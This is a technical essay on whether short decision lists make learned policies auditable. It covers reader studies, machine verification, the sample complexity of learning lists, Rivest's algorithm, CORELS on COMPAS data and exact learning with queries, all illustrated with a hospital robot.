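*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) shows that it is also easy to get the reason for a single decision wrong. Suppose the robot, still using its original list, stops for someone in the corridor while its battery is charged. It stopped because a person was near and the battery was not low. With a low battery, it would have moved even with the person there. But the third rule, which made it stop, doesn't mention the battery, so someone who looked only at that rule would think the nearby person was the whole reason.

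Sometimes the rule that applied tests more features than are needed to guarantee the output. In one of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's examples, the rule tests five features, but two of them are enough. If any of the other three changes, another rule applies and gives the same output. To find this out, a reader has to check the rules below the one that applied as well as those above it.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a model comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and find a sufficient reason for its decision, with no superfluous features. They conjecture that any fixed method of doing this by hand will leave superfluous features in the reason for some decision list. This standard is demanding, since an auditor can usually accept a reason that is too long. They also describe a manual method that always gives a correct reason. The reader takes the features in the rule that applied and,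 for each earlier rule with a different output, adds one feature that kept that rule from applying. For the robot, this gives exactly the right answer, but a list of several hundred rules requires a long search for every decision.

### What the features stand for

The robot's policy could be even shorter than three rules:

1. $z_{17} > 0.4$: stop
2. otherwise: move

Here $z_{17}$ is a number that a neural network computes from the camera image. The list has one rule with one literal, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it until someone establishes what $z_{17}$ responds to. The number might be high when a person is near. It might also be high when the corridor lights are on, if most of the training images with people in them came from lit corridors.

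Lipton's second notion of transparency, decomposability, covers this problem. It requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation, so it excludes some models with anonymous or highly engineered features, even if the rest of the model is simple. Lipton adds that simple models often need such features to perform as well as networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. He makes the point about linear models, but it applies equally to rules, because a list may be short when most of the difficult computation happens in producing its features.

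The tree policies for Pong avoided this problem because a threshold on the position of a ball or paddle has a plain meaning. A robot with a camera gets no such numbers unless another system extracts them from the image. If the extracted feature is called "person near", that name is only a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. To test it, an auditor would have to show the network people at different distances, in different light and partly hidden by trolleys, as well as empty corridors. A short decision list doesn't reduce the number of these tests.

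The problem affects solvers as much as readers. A proof that the robot never moves when $z_{17} > 0.4$ does not cover people the feature fails to detect.

### Effort measured by machine

Lipton's two amounts of work can be estimated without asking any readers. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games described by the objects on the screen. They used VIPER and related methods to distill trained networks into linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks. Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies.

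To compare the policies, Kohler and colleagues rewrote them as plain Python programs with every operation spelled out, and ran the programs on the same type of processor. They used the time to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Without the rewriting, large and small policies of the same kind scored almost the same, because the software obscured the difference.

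Trees did better than networks on time, but networks could do better on program size than trees with a similar number of parameters. A network offered the best balance of effort and reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, while a tree did for Pong. None of the distilled policies reached the score that counted as solving the Atari game Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers.

Kohler and colleagues also object to Bastani and colleagues' measuring interpretability by verification time, because that time depends partly on the software. In their own verification test, Kohler and colleagues timed only networks, on 500 random queries per task, and found that verification became much slower as the networks grew. They also reject the number of nodes as a complete measure, because a single decision uses only a few of a tree's nodes.

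Kohler and colleagues tested no human readers and used computing time and size as substitutes. Computing time probably makes formulas and networks look easier for people than they are, because a processor multiplies two numbers about as easily as it compares them and a person doesn't. One of their linear policies, for the car that has to climb out of a valley, multiplies the car's position by 0.969 and its speed by 30.83, adds a constant, calculates two more sums of this kind, and picks the action with the largest sum. Most people would rather check whether the speed is above a threshold. Kohler and colleagues report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but this holds mainly for time. Their ranking by size agrees with Lipton's argument, which isn't an experiment. They also didn't test decision lists.

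*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) shows that simulatability can be measured directly by testing people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and the measure was the share of correct answers. They also answered questions about how the formula behaved when one variable changed within an interval.

### Experiments with readers

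Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, gave end users problems to solve with decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features. Tables did significantly better on accuracy, response time and users' confidence, and most users found them the easiest to use. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each, like the five-row table of the robot's actions, so a reader doesn't have to work out which earlier rules failed. But tables can grow quickly, since ten yes/no features require 1,024 rows unless some can be merged.

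Lakkaraju and colleagues tested decision lists with 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford, all familiar with if-then-else statements. Each student received either a decision set or a decision list for diagnosing diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a partial description of a patient was enough to be sure of a diagnosis. In two further questions, they described in plain language the patients to whom the model would assign a given disease.

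| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

One of the most common mistakes with lists was forgetting that a rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. Critics of decision lists would predict this error, and these students made it even though they had been trained in the logic involved. The result on descriptions is also the most important one for an auditor who wants to know when a policy takes a certain action.

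The size of the difference is less certain. The two models came from different learning methods, so the students saw different rules as well as different formats. With 47 students writing two descriptions each, the 17 per cent for lists amounts to roughly eight correct answers, and the average time of 397 seconds is based only on those. Decision sets also need a tie-breaking procedure for when two rules with different outputs both apply, and a default for when no rule applies. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' datasets, the tie-breaker or the default decided between 14 and 22 per cent of cases. Their method discourages overlaps but measures them only on the data, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that rules can still conflict on other inputs. An auditor checking for forbidden actions has to consider those inputs too.

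*An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation* notes that most user studies, including these two, compare formats to argue that a proposed one is better than some alternative. Such comparisons reveal little about which properties of a format make the difference. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) examined such properties in a survey with 69 respondents, and found evidence that the depth of the leaves and the amount of branching affect how well people understand a tree. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) varied the visual layout of rules and found that some design choices strongly affected how efficiently people read the rules, but hardly affected how accurately they read them. A better layout might therefore save an auditor time without preventing many mistakes.

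### Whether readers notice mistakes

The largest of these studies came closest to an auditor's task, although it used a linear formula instead of rules. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the formula's help. The formula used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. All of them saw the same apartments, and the same predictions for the ordinary ones, so only the presentation differed.

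In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve test apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, as one would expect from Lipton's test. They did not follow the model more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate on average. People who saw all eight coefficients were worst at guessing the predictions, worse even than those who saw no coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned this last comparison, but they found the same result in their second experiment.

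The experiment used the last two apartments to test whether people notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. One test apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so its bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the predicted price. The coefficients showed the cause of the error, yet participants who could see them stayed closer, on average, to the inflated prediction than participants who couldn't. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

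Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and those then shown the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw coefficients in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. As in the third experiment, an auditor could decide what the robot ought to do in a situation before looking up what its list makes it do.

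These results don't transfer directly to audits of policies. The participants were lay people recruited online and paid a flat fee, and they were asked to estimate prices, not to look for faults. A coefficient is also harder to connect with a bad outcome than a rule ending in "move". Still, the experiments are evidence against the assumption that people will notice a fault because they can see the part of the model that causes it.

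Recent clinical work often measures which explanations readers like. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred decision-tree explanations to those based on probabilities or on what would have changed the result. The paper cautions that this is a preference, and that further research must establish whether trees improve understanding, appropriate reliance or clinical performance. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* compares raw rules with a radar chart and a list of risk factors for radiotherapy patients, and asks users how useful and interpretable they find each.

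### A machine in place of the reader

Advocates of short rules can reply that none of this matters if a machine does the checking. A solver still accounts for the first eight rules when it evaluates the ninth. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to find the fault in the toy Pong tree, even though it had only 31 nodes and would fit on a page. Despite their criticism, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev see good reason to use trees and lists, because programs can usually compute correct and minimal reasons for a tree's or list's decisions quickly. A person then reads the computed reason instead of the list.

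This reply succeeds when someone has written down the requirement in terms of features whose meaning is established. The difficulty is with unwritten requirements. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to these goals, which people consider important but struggle to state as formal objectives.

His example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The data supported this because those patients had received more aggressive treatment and died less often. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, patients with asthma would receive less of the treatment that had protected them. A solver would detect this problem only if someone had already written a requirement about asthma, whereas a doctor who read the line "asthma: low risk" might object at once.

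This is the best argument for rules that people can read, but it depends on readers noticing what the rules say. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that readers will, though they don't settle the question for rules. Neither does the study of decision sets and lists, in which students described what a model did but didn't have to judge whether it was right.

### Looking for known faults

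A better test would be to give readers policies with known faults and count how many faults they find. As in the apartment experiments, researchers would show the same policy in different forms, such as a list, a tree and a table, so that only the presentation varied. They could plant a fault by swapping two rules, as in the robot's original list, or by choosing a feature that responds to the wrong thing. Some policies would have no faults, so that readers who object to everything would not score well.

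Half the readers would get the requirement in writing. The other half would get only a description of the policy's job, which is closer to the doctor's position in the pneumonia case. One comparison group could query the policy but not see its rules, and another would have a solver. The lists would need to range from about five to several hundred rules.

Such a trial would need more people than the study with 47 students. If people who can only query a policy find 50 per cent of the faults and people who read its list find 70 per cent, the trial would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, assuming one fault per person.

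If readers of short lists found more of the undescribed faults than people who could only send queries, short rules would have a value that solvers can't replace, and the results for longer lists would show the length at which that value disappears. If they found no more, an auditor would have little reason to read the list but good reason to give it to a solver.

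## Whether a short list can be found from examples

An auditor needs a written decision list to read or give to a solver. If a neural network controls the robot, the auditor has to find that list from recordings of what the robot observed and did. The list should reproduce the recorded actions and also match what the robot does later. When each rule has only one or two literals, a simple algorithm finds such a list quickly, but the list may be long. Finding the shortest one is much harder.

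### How many recordings are enough

Learning theorists usually study this question in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025) describes it in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner receives $m$ examples, each an input paired with the policy's output. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that the learner doesn't know. From these examples the learner produces a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it disagrees with the policy on a new input from the same distribution. The learner succeeds if this error is at most $\varepsilon$. Because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance, the model allows the learner to fail with probability at most $\delta$.

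Suppose the policy belongs to a finite class $H$ of possible hypotheses, and the learner returns any member of $H$ that agrees with all $m$ examples. Then it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The proof takes a few lines. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is more than $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis agrees with the policy on one random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so it agrees on all $m$ with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses. The probability that any of them agrees with the whole sample is therefore at most

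$$|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives the bound. If no bad hypothesis agrees with the sample, the learner can choose any hypothesis that does.

To apply the bound to decision lists, one has to count them. With 20 features and one literal per rule there are 40 possible conditions, or 41 with the condition that is always true. Rivest counts generously: each condition can be absent, paired with one output or paired with the other, and the conditions can come in any order. That makes at most $3^{41} \times 41!$ lists, a number whose natural logarithm is about 159. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the bound asks for about 16,400 examples. Only about 5.1 billion lists have five rules or fewer, and for these 2,700 examples are enough. The same calculation for other classes gives:

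| Features | Literals per rule | Lists of any length | At most five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 16,400 | 2,700 |
| 20 | up to 2 | 544,000 | 4,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 246 million | 7,000 |

So knowing that a policy has a short list saves a great many examples, provided the learner can find a list that short.

This bound grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Cutting $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 920 examples, whereas cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of ten multiplies the total by ten. The bound is also pessimistic. For the hospital robot's three features, it gives about 2,100 examples, although only eight inputs exist, because it must hold even for distributions in which some of the eight hardly ever occur.

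An auditor with access to the policy can label as many inputs as she likes by running the policy on them, but independent inputs are harder to get. Two camera readings taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so 16,400 consecutive readings provide far less information than 16,400 independent ones. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that produced the sample. If the robot moves to a hospital with busier corridors, the auditor has to start again with a new sample.

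### Rivest's algorithm on the robot

Rivest's algorithm builds the list from the top. It repeats these steps:

1. If all the remaining examples have the same output, make that output the default and stop.
2. Otherwise, go through the possible conditions until one is true of at least one remaining example and every remaining example it is true of has the same output.
3. Write that condition and output as the next rule.
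4. Delete the examples that the rule covers.

Here are five recordings of the original robot, the one that moves near people when its battery is low:

| Example | Stop signal | Battery low | Person near | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | stop |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | stop |
| 3 | no | yes | no | move |
| 4 | no | no | yes | stop |
| 5 | no | no | no | move |

Suppose the algorithm tries the conditions in the order "stop signal", "battery low", "person near", and then their negations. "Stop signal" is true of examples 1 and 2, and the robot stopped both times, so the first rule is "stop signal: stop". Of the remaining examples 3, 4 and 5, "battery low" is true only of example 3, which gives "battery low: move". "Person near" is then true only of example 4, which gives "person near: stop". The action in example 5 becomes the default, and the algorithm has recovered the robot's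 own list.

It was lucky with the order. If it tries a different condition first, it finds a different list:

| Tried first | List found | Inputs on which the list is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| stop signal | stop signal: stop; battery low: move; person near: stop; otherwise: move | none |
| battery low | battery low: move; stop signal: stop; person near: stop; otherwise: move | stop signal and low battery |
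| person near | person near: stop; stop signal: stop; otherwise: move | no stop signal, low battery and a person near |

All three lists reproduce all five recordings. The last is the shortest, but it describes the repaired robot instead of the real one. An auditor who found it would conclude that the robot never moves when a person is near. Five examples are far too few, but the same error can occur with thousands if the missing input is rare enough.

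In the middle row, the algorithm began with a rule that contradicts the robot's policy, since the robot obeys a stop signal whatever its battery level. The algorithm still completed its list, and it always does so when some list $(f_1, v_1), (f_2, v_2), \dots$ in the class reproduces all the examples. However many examples the algorithm has deleted, let $f_j$ be the first condition in that list that is true of any remaining example. Every remaining example that satisfies $f_j$ fails all the earlier conditions, so its output must be $v_j$. The algorithm can therefore use $(f_j, v_j)$ as its next rule if it hasn't already found another.

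The algorithm fails only if no list in the class reproduces the examples. The auditor can then conclude that the policy either is not deterministic or cannot be written as a list in that class.

With 20 yes/no features and one literal per rule, the search takes little computation. The algorithm tests at most 41 conditions on at most 16,400 examples in each of at most 41 rounds, so it makes fewer than 28 million checks. The work grows quickly as rules get longer. Blum's conversion of the Atari Pong tree, for example, gives rules with up to eight literals. A policy with such rules and 20 features would have 45 million possible conditions but only about a million possible inputs, so it would be easier to record the policy's action on every input.

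Bun and Fang (2026), in *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow*, adapt Rivest's algorithm to sensitive records, such as recordings that include patients. Their version chooses each rule at random, strongly favoring conditions that make few mistakes on the remaining examples, so that the finished list reveals little about any single record. The number of examples it needs still grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible conditions, as in the original algorithm. To get this privacy, the auditor has to accept a list that may contradict some of the recordings.

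### Why the shortest list is hard to find

The step that looks for a usable condition leaves a free choice, and Rivest suggests using it to keep the list short, for instance by taking the condition that accounts for the most examples. This often helps but can go wrong. Suppose an auditor has recordings of six stops. A person was near in stops 1, 2 and 3, and there was a stop signal in stops 4, 5 and 6. Stops 1, 2, 4 and 5 also happened to fall within visiting hours. In a seventh recording, the robot moved outside visiting hours with nobody near and no stop signal. Two rules are enough:

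1. person near: stop
2. stop signal: stop
3. otherwise: move

But "visiting hours" accounts for four stops and the other conditions for only three each, so the algorithm begins with "visiting hours: stop". It then needs a second rule for stop 3 and a third for stop 6, and one of the three rules would mislead readers.

With more features and more recordings, the auditor has to choose the fewest features that together account for every stop. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. Rivest points out that finding the shortest decision list consistent with a sample is NP-hard too, and cites work on set covering as one way to prove it.

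Finding a list close to the shortest is also hard. *Lower Bounds on Learning Decision Lists and Trees* (Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp, 1996) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a list within a factor of $2^{(\log n)^c}$ of the shortest, for any $c$ below 1, unless all problems in NP have algorithms that are only slightly slower than polynomial. Here $n$ measures the size of the problem, and the factor grows faster than any power of $\log n$. The result holds even with a fixed limit on the number of literals per rule.

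These theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a general guarantee that a short list can be found efficiently, but they don't imply that one will be hard to find from a particular robot's recordings. If Rivest's algorithm returns a list of 40 rules, the auditor can't conclude that the policy has no list of five.

### A few relevant features among many

The problem is worst when the policy observes thousands of features but uses only a few. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives the example of a text document described by the frequencies of 100,000 words. If the policy is a list of at most five one-literal rules, the bound above implies that about 7,000 examples determine it well enough. But there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ such lists, and testing them all at a billion per second would take hundreds of billions of years. Rivest's algorithm is fast but may return a list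 of any length, for which the bound rises to 246 million examples.

An attribute-efficient algorithm would avoid both problems. It would learn a list of $r$ one-literal rules over $n$ features in time polynomial in $n$, using a number of examples polynomial in $r$ and $\log n$. The paper, by Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio, compares earlier methods with their new algorithm. In the table, $O$ leaves out constant factors, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out logarithmic factors as well.

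| Method | Examples | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's algorithm, in Littlestone's version | $O(rn)$ | $O(rn^2)$ |
| Majority vote of all consistent lists | $O(r \log n)$ | $n^{O(r)}$ |
| Winnow | $2^{O(r)} \log n$ | $2^{O(r)}\, n \log n$ |
| Klivans and Servedio | $2^{\tilde{O}(r^{1/3})} \log n$ | $n^{\tilde{O}(r^{1/3})}$ |

Winnow, which Nick Littlestone published in 1988, works with weighted votes instead of rules. Any one-literal decision list can be written as such a vote. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the original robot stops exactly when

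$$4s - 2b + p > 0$$

where $s$, $b$ and $p$ again stand for the stop signal, the low battery and the nearby person. The weight of each rule has to outvote all the rules below it together, so the weights roughly double from one rule to the next going up the list. Winnow starts from neutral weights and multiplies or divides them whenever it makes a mistake. The number of mistakes grows with the square of the total weight, and this is why the cost is exponential in $r$.

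Klivans and Servedio reduced the weights by including products of several features in the weighted vote. With products of about $r^{1/3}$ features, the total weight falls from about $2^r$ to about $2^{r^{1/3}}$. Their algorithm then runs Winnow on the products. The trade-off between the size of the products and the size of the weights is close to the best possible, so a substantially better result would need a different approach or a closer analysis of this one.

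The algorithm returns a weighted vote over a very large number of products, not a decision list. An auditor can use the vote to predict what the policy will do, but it doesn't provide five rules that the auditor can read.

Theorists improved both the upper and lower bounds on this trade-off in 2012. Better bounds are also known for lists whose outputs seldom alternate. Bun and Fang give Winnow's mistake bound as $O(r^{2D} \log n)$ for a list whose output changes at most $D$ times from top to bottom. If every rule says "stop" and the default is "move", then $D = 1$, and the bound is only $r^2 \log n$. For the general case, they still quote a bound exponential in $r$. *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* suggests that such improvements may be limited. It uses cryptographic tools to construct a class of decision lists that an algorithm can learn from few examples,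 or in polynomial time, but not both at once. The class is artificial, however, and *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* still treats the question as open for short lists in general.

### What search achieves in practice

In practice, programs can often find the best short list for a given set of data and prove that it is the best. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, which does this by giving every list a score and searching for the lowest:

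$$R = \text{share of examples misclassified} + \lambda K$$

Here $K$ is the number of rules before the default, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra rule has to correct the output for at least half a per cent of the examples to be worth including.

CORELS builds lists from the top, choosing from a fixed stock of conditions, and uses branch and bound to avoid examining most of the possible lists. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 per cent of the examples, for a score of $0.33 + 3 \times 0.005 = 0.345$. The program then reaches a two-rule beginning whose rules have already misclassified 33 per cent of all the examples. Rules added below can't correct these mistakes, because the examples never reach them. Any continuation also has at least three rules, so it scores at least 0.345 and can't beat the best list. The program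 therefore scores the two-rule list itself and discards all its continuations. With 122 conditions to choose from, about 1.7 million of those continuations add exactly three rules.

The program can also save work when two beginnings have the same conditions in a different order. Both leave the same examples for the rules below, so the program needs to keep only the more accurate one. Angelino and colleagues couldn't solve most problems of a reasonable size without this step.

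Their best-known test concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. The data covered 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, 46 per cent of whom were charged with a new crime within two years. Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and ran CORELS ten times, each time leaving out one part for testing. In seven of the ten runs the best list was this one or close to it:

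1. aged 18–20 and male: yes
2. aged 21–22 with two or three prior offences: yes
3. more than three prior offences: yes
4. otherwise: no

In the other three runs, the list had four rules. Average accuracy on the test data was 66.5 per cent, against 66.0 per cent for COMPAS, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Always answering "no" would have been correct about 54 per cent of the time. A list with two rules, based only on age and prior offences, also did about as well as COMPAS.

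For predicting reoffending, a very short list exists and a program can find it. But Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on whether defendants reoffended, not on their COMPAS scores. The list is a possible replacement for COMPAS, but it may not match COMPAS's predictions, because two predictors that are each right two-thirds of the time can disagree about many people. A short list also doesn't settle questions of fairness. When race was among the available conditions, CORELS never selected it, but the lists still wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did.

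The running times depend heavily on the price of a rule. On records of people whom the New York police had stopped and searched, with 46 possible conditions and about 50,000 training examples, the averages were:

| $\lambda$ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

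The last column counts from the start of the run. The program spends most of its time on the proof. The proof is useful for an audit because it can establish that no better list exists, not just that the program failed to find one. However, it covers only the given examples, conditions and value of $\lambda$.

These results don't contradict the hardness theorems, which concern the worst case. The problem CORELS solves is also hard in the worst case, but on these data its bounds ruled out most of the possible lists. The table shows that the search takes longer as $\lambda$ falls. Finding the shortest list that agrees with all 16,400 recordings of a policy would require a $\lambda$ so low that removing rules could never make up for a single error. If the policy has a list of five rules, any $\lambda$ below about 0.000012 will do. That threshold is about 1/200 of the lowest value in the table.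 But recordings of a deterministic policy have none of the unpredictability of crime records, and once the program has found a list without errors, it can discard any list whose opening rules make a mistake. The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long the search would take for a policy.

### Work since CORELS

*Falling Trees* (2026), published nine years after CORELS, still describes CORELS as unique in fully optimising rule lists. The paper concerns falling rule lists, in which the estimated risk decreases from each rule to the next, so that the people at greatest risk come first. Its method does not need a predefined set of conditions, and it adds branches to the list only where a list alone would perform badly.

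*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys other work that changes what the search minimises. It includes methods from 2021 that use logic solvers to minimise the total number of literals instead of the number of rules. This total is closer to the reading effort that Lakkaraju and colleagues measured, though it doesn't count the literals in earlier rules again for each later rule. A method from 2025 generates new rules during the search, but it adds up the votes of all the rules that apply, so its result isn't a decision list.

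*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS, which returns a single list, to find every list whose score is close to the best. An auditor could use these lists to see where they disagree. For the five recordings of the robot, the collection would include all three lists in the table above if $\lambda$ were small, and comparing them would show which inputs still need testing. The number of lists to examine can grow exponentially with their length, so this is practical only for short lists.

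It is less clear that exact search improves accuracy. According to *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), greedy methods are often optimal or nearly so in cases where researchers can compute the optimum. Similarly, Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and the greedy methods they tried on the Broward County data. A greedy method may be enough for someone who only wants good predictions. An auditor has more reason to want exact search, because she may need to know that no shorter list exists.

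### What a small average error leaves out

Short lists are easier to find when a small average error is acceptable, partly because many more short lists then qualify. If a list has 20 one-literal rules, each on a different feature, and all inputs are equally likely, half of the inputs satisfy the first rule, half of the rest satisfy the second, and so on. Fewer than 1 per cent get past the seventh rule, and deleting the last 13 rules can change the output only for those inputs. *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* (2019) proves a general version for rules with several literals. The number of rules one has to keep depends on the number of literals per rule and the permitted error, but not on how many rules or features the original list had.

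A short list tends to leave out rules that rarely apply, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most. CORELS excludes them by design, since every rule in its best list must decide the output for at least a share $\lambda$ of the examples. At $\lambda = 0.005$, it will leave out a rule that applies to one input in 300, even if the recordings contain dozens of such cases and the rule is right in all of them.

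Rivest's algorithm accounts for every example it receives, so it misses a rule only if the sample contains no case of it. The table gives the probability of this for 16,400 independent examples:

| How often the rule applies | Probability that no example shows it |
|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 19% |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 85% |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 98% |

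If the examples include no input to which the rule applies, the learned list can get those inputs right only by chance. For the robot with a low battery and a person nearby, the result depended on which condition the algorithm tried first. The list meets the PAC standard even if it gets such inputs wrong, because an error on one input in a million is far below the permitted 1 per cent. A second random sample of the same size, kept back for testing, would be just as likely to contain no such input.

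Servedio gives these rare "corner cases" as the reason that the PAC model doesn't require exact correctness. A robot may still meet them often. At ten decisions a second, it makes a million in about 28 hours, so a fault on one input in a million would occur roughly once a day. To have a 95 per cent chance of recording the fault at least once, an auditor would need about three million independent examples. If she can choose the robot's inputs, she doesn't have to wait for the faulty one to occur by chance.

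## Whether the list can be identified exactly

An auditor who can choose the robot's inputs can look for a list that agrees with the policy on every input, including the rare ones, not just one with a small average error. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) set out the standard model of this task, called exact learning. The learner knows that the target belongs to some class, such as the decision lists with one literal per rule, and learns about it only by asking questions. Its single final answer must be exactly right.

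In a membership query, the learner chooses an input and receives the target's output. For the hospital robot, the auditor might arrange for no stop signal, a low battery and a person nearby, and see that the robot moves. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis. If the hypothesis agrees with the target everywhere, the reply is "yes" and the learner has finished. Otherwise, the reply is a counterexample, an input on which the two differ. If the auditor proposed the repaired list as a description of the original robot, the only possible counterexample would be the input described above. When several counterexamples exist, the learner can't choose which one it gets, so its method has to work with any of them.

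Angluin defined four other kinds of query, one of which matches the robot's safety requirement. In a disjointness query, the auditor names a set of inputs and learns whether the target outputs "yes" on any of them. If "yes" means "move" and the set contains every input with a person near, the answer shows whether the robot ever moves when a person is near. That would settle the audit without identifying the list. A solver can answer the query if it has the list. Without the list, an auditor can usually make only membership queries, which anyone who can operate the robot can make.

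### One input among a billion

A policy can have a very simple decision list that membership queries can't find in practice. Suppose a drug cabinet has $n$ switches, and $x_i$ is true when switch $i$ is up. The cabinet opens on output 1 and follows this list:

not $x_1$: 0; not $x_2$: 0; … ; not $x_n$: 0; otherwise: 1

A lock with $n$ switches that opens only when every switch is up can be written as a decision list that outputs 0 if "not $x_i$" holds for any switch $i$, and 1 otherwise. Any other code has an equally simple list, which tests $x_i$ instead of "not $x_i$" wherever the code has a switch down. There are therefore $2^n$ such lists, and each outputs 1 on a single input. An auditor who tries a combination and gets 0 rules out only one list, so in the worst case she needs $2^n - 1$ queries to identify the right one.

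Trying every combination of 30 switches takes more than a billion queries, or about 12 days at a thousand per second. With 50 switches it takes about 36,000 years. Choosing combinations at random doesn't help much, since a million different tests of the 30-switch cabinet have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including the code. Anyone who has the list can read the code directly from it, because only the default outputs 1 and an input reaches the default only if every switch is up.

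Angluin proved that a learner who proposes whole hypotheses may still need $2^n - 1$ questions if the reply to a wrong one is just "no". Proposing hypotheses helps more if the reply includes a counterexample. For example, if the auditor proposes the list "otherwise: 0", which describes a cabinet that never opens, the only possible counterexample is the code, so the auditor learns it from one reply.

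The two kinds of query also work well together. Suppose the cabinet ignores some of its 30 switches, and the auditor doesn't know which. A counterexample to "otherwise: 0" gives her one combination that opens it. Starting from that combination, she flips each switch in turn, flipping it back before trying the next. If the cabinet doesn't open, the rule depends on that switch. She can therefore identify the rule exactly with one counterexample and 30 membership queries.

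### What a short list guarantees

The cabinet's rules are short, but there are 30 of them, and this is why random tests so rarely find the code. A list with $r$ rules of at most $k$ literals mentions at most $kr$ features. Take any input that produces a certain output. Every other input with the same values for those $kr$ features produces the same output. If the auditor sets each feature by tossing a fair coin, she matches all these values with probability at least $2^{-kr}$. So for every output $v$ that occurs at all,

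$$\Pr[\text{output} = v] \ge 2^{-kr}$$

With $k = 2$ and $r = 5$, each output occurs on at least 1 in 1,024 inputs. The probability that $m$ independent tests all miss a given output is at most $(1 - 1/1024)^m$, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,070 tests. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many features the policy observes.

The auditor can also use the bound to check a requirement, such as that the policy never moves when a person is near. She sets "person near" to "yes" in every test and sets each of the other features by a coin toss. With "person near" fixed, the policy still has a list of at most five rules with at most two literals each. If the policy ever violates the requirement, about 3,070 tests will reveal a violation with 95 per cent probability.

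Decision lists allow a better bound than $2^{-kr}$. A given rule is certain to apply if all its own literals are true and at least one literal in each earlier rule is false. This means fixing at most $k + r - 1$ features, or six instead of ten in the example. Each output therefore occurs on at least 1 in 64 inputs, and 191 tests are enough.

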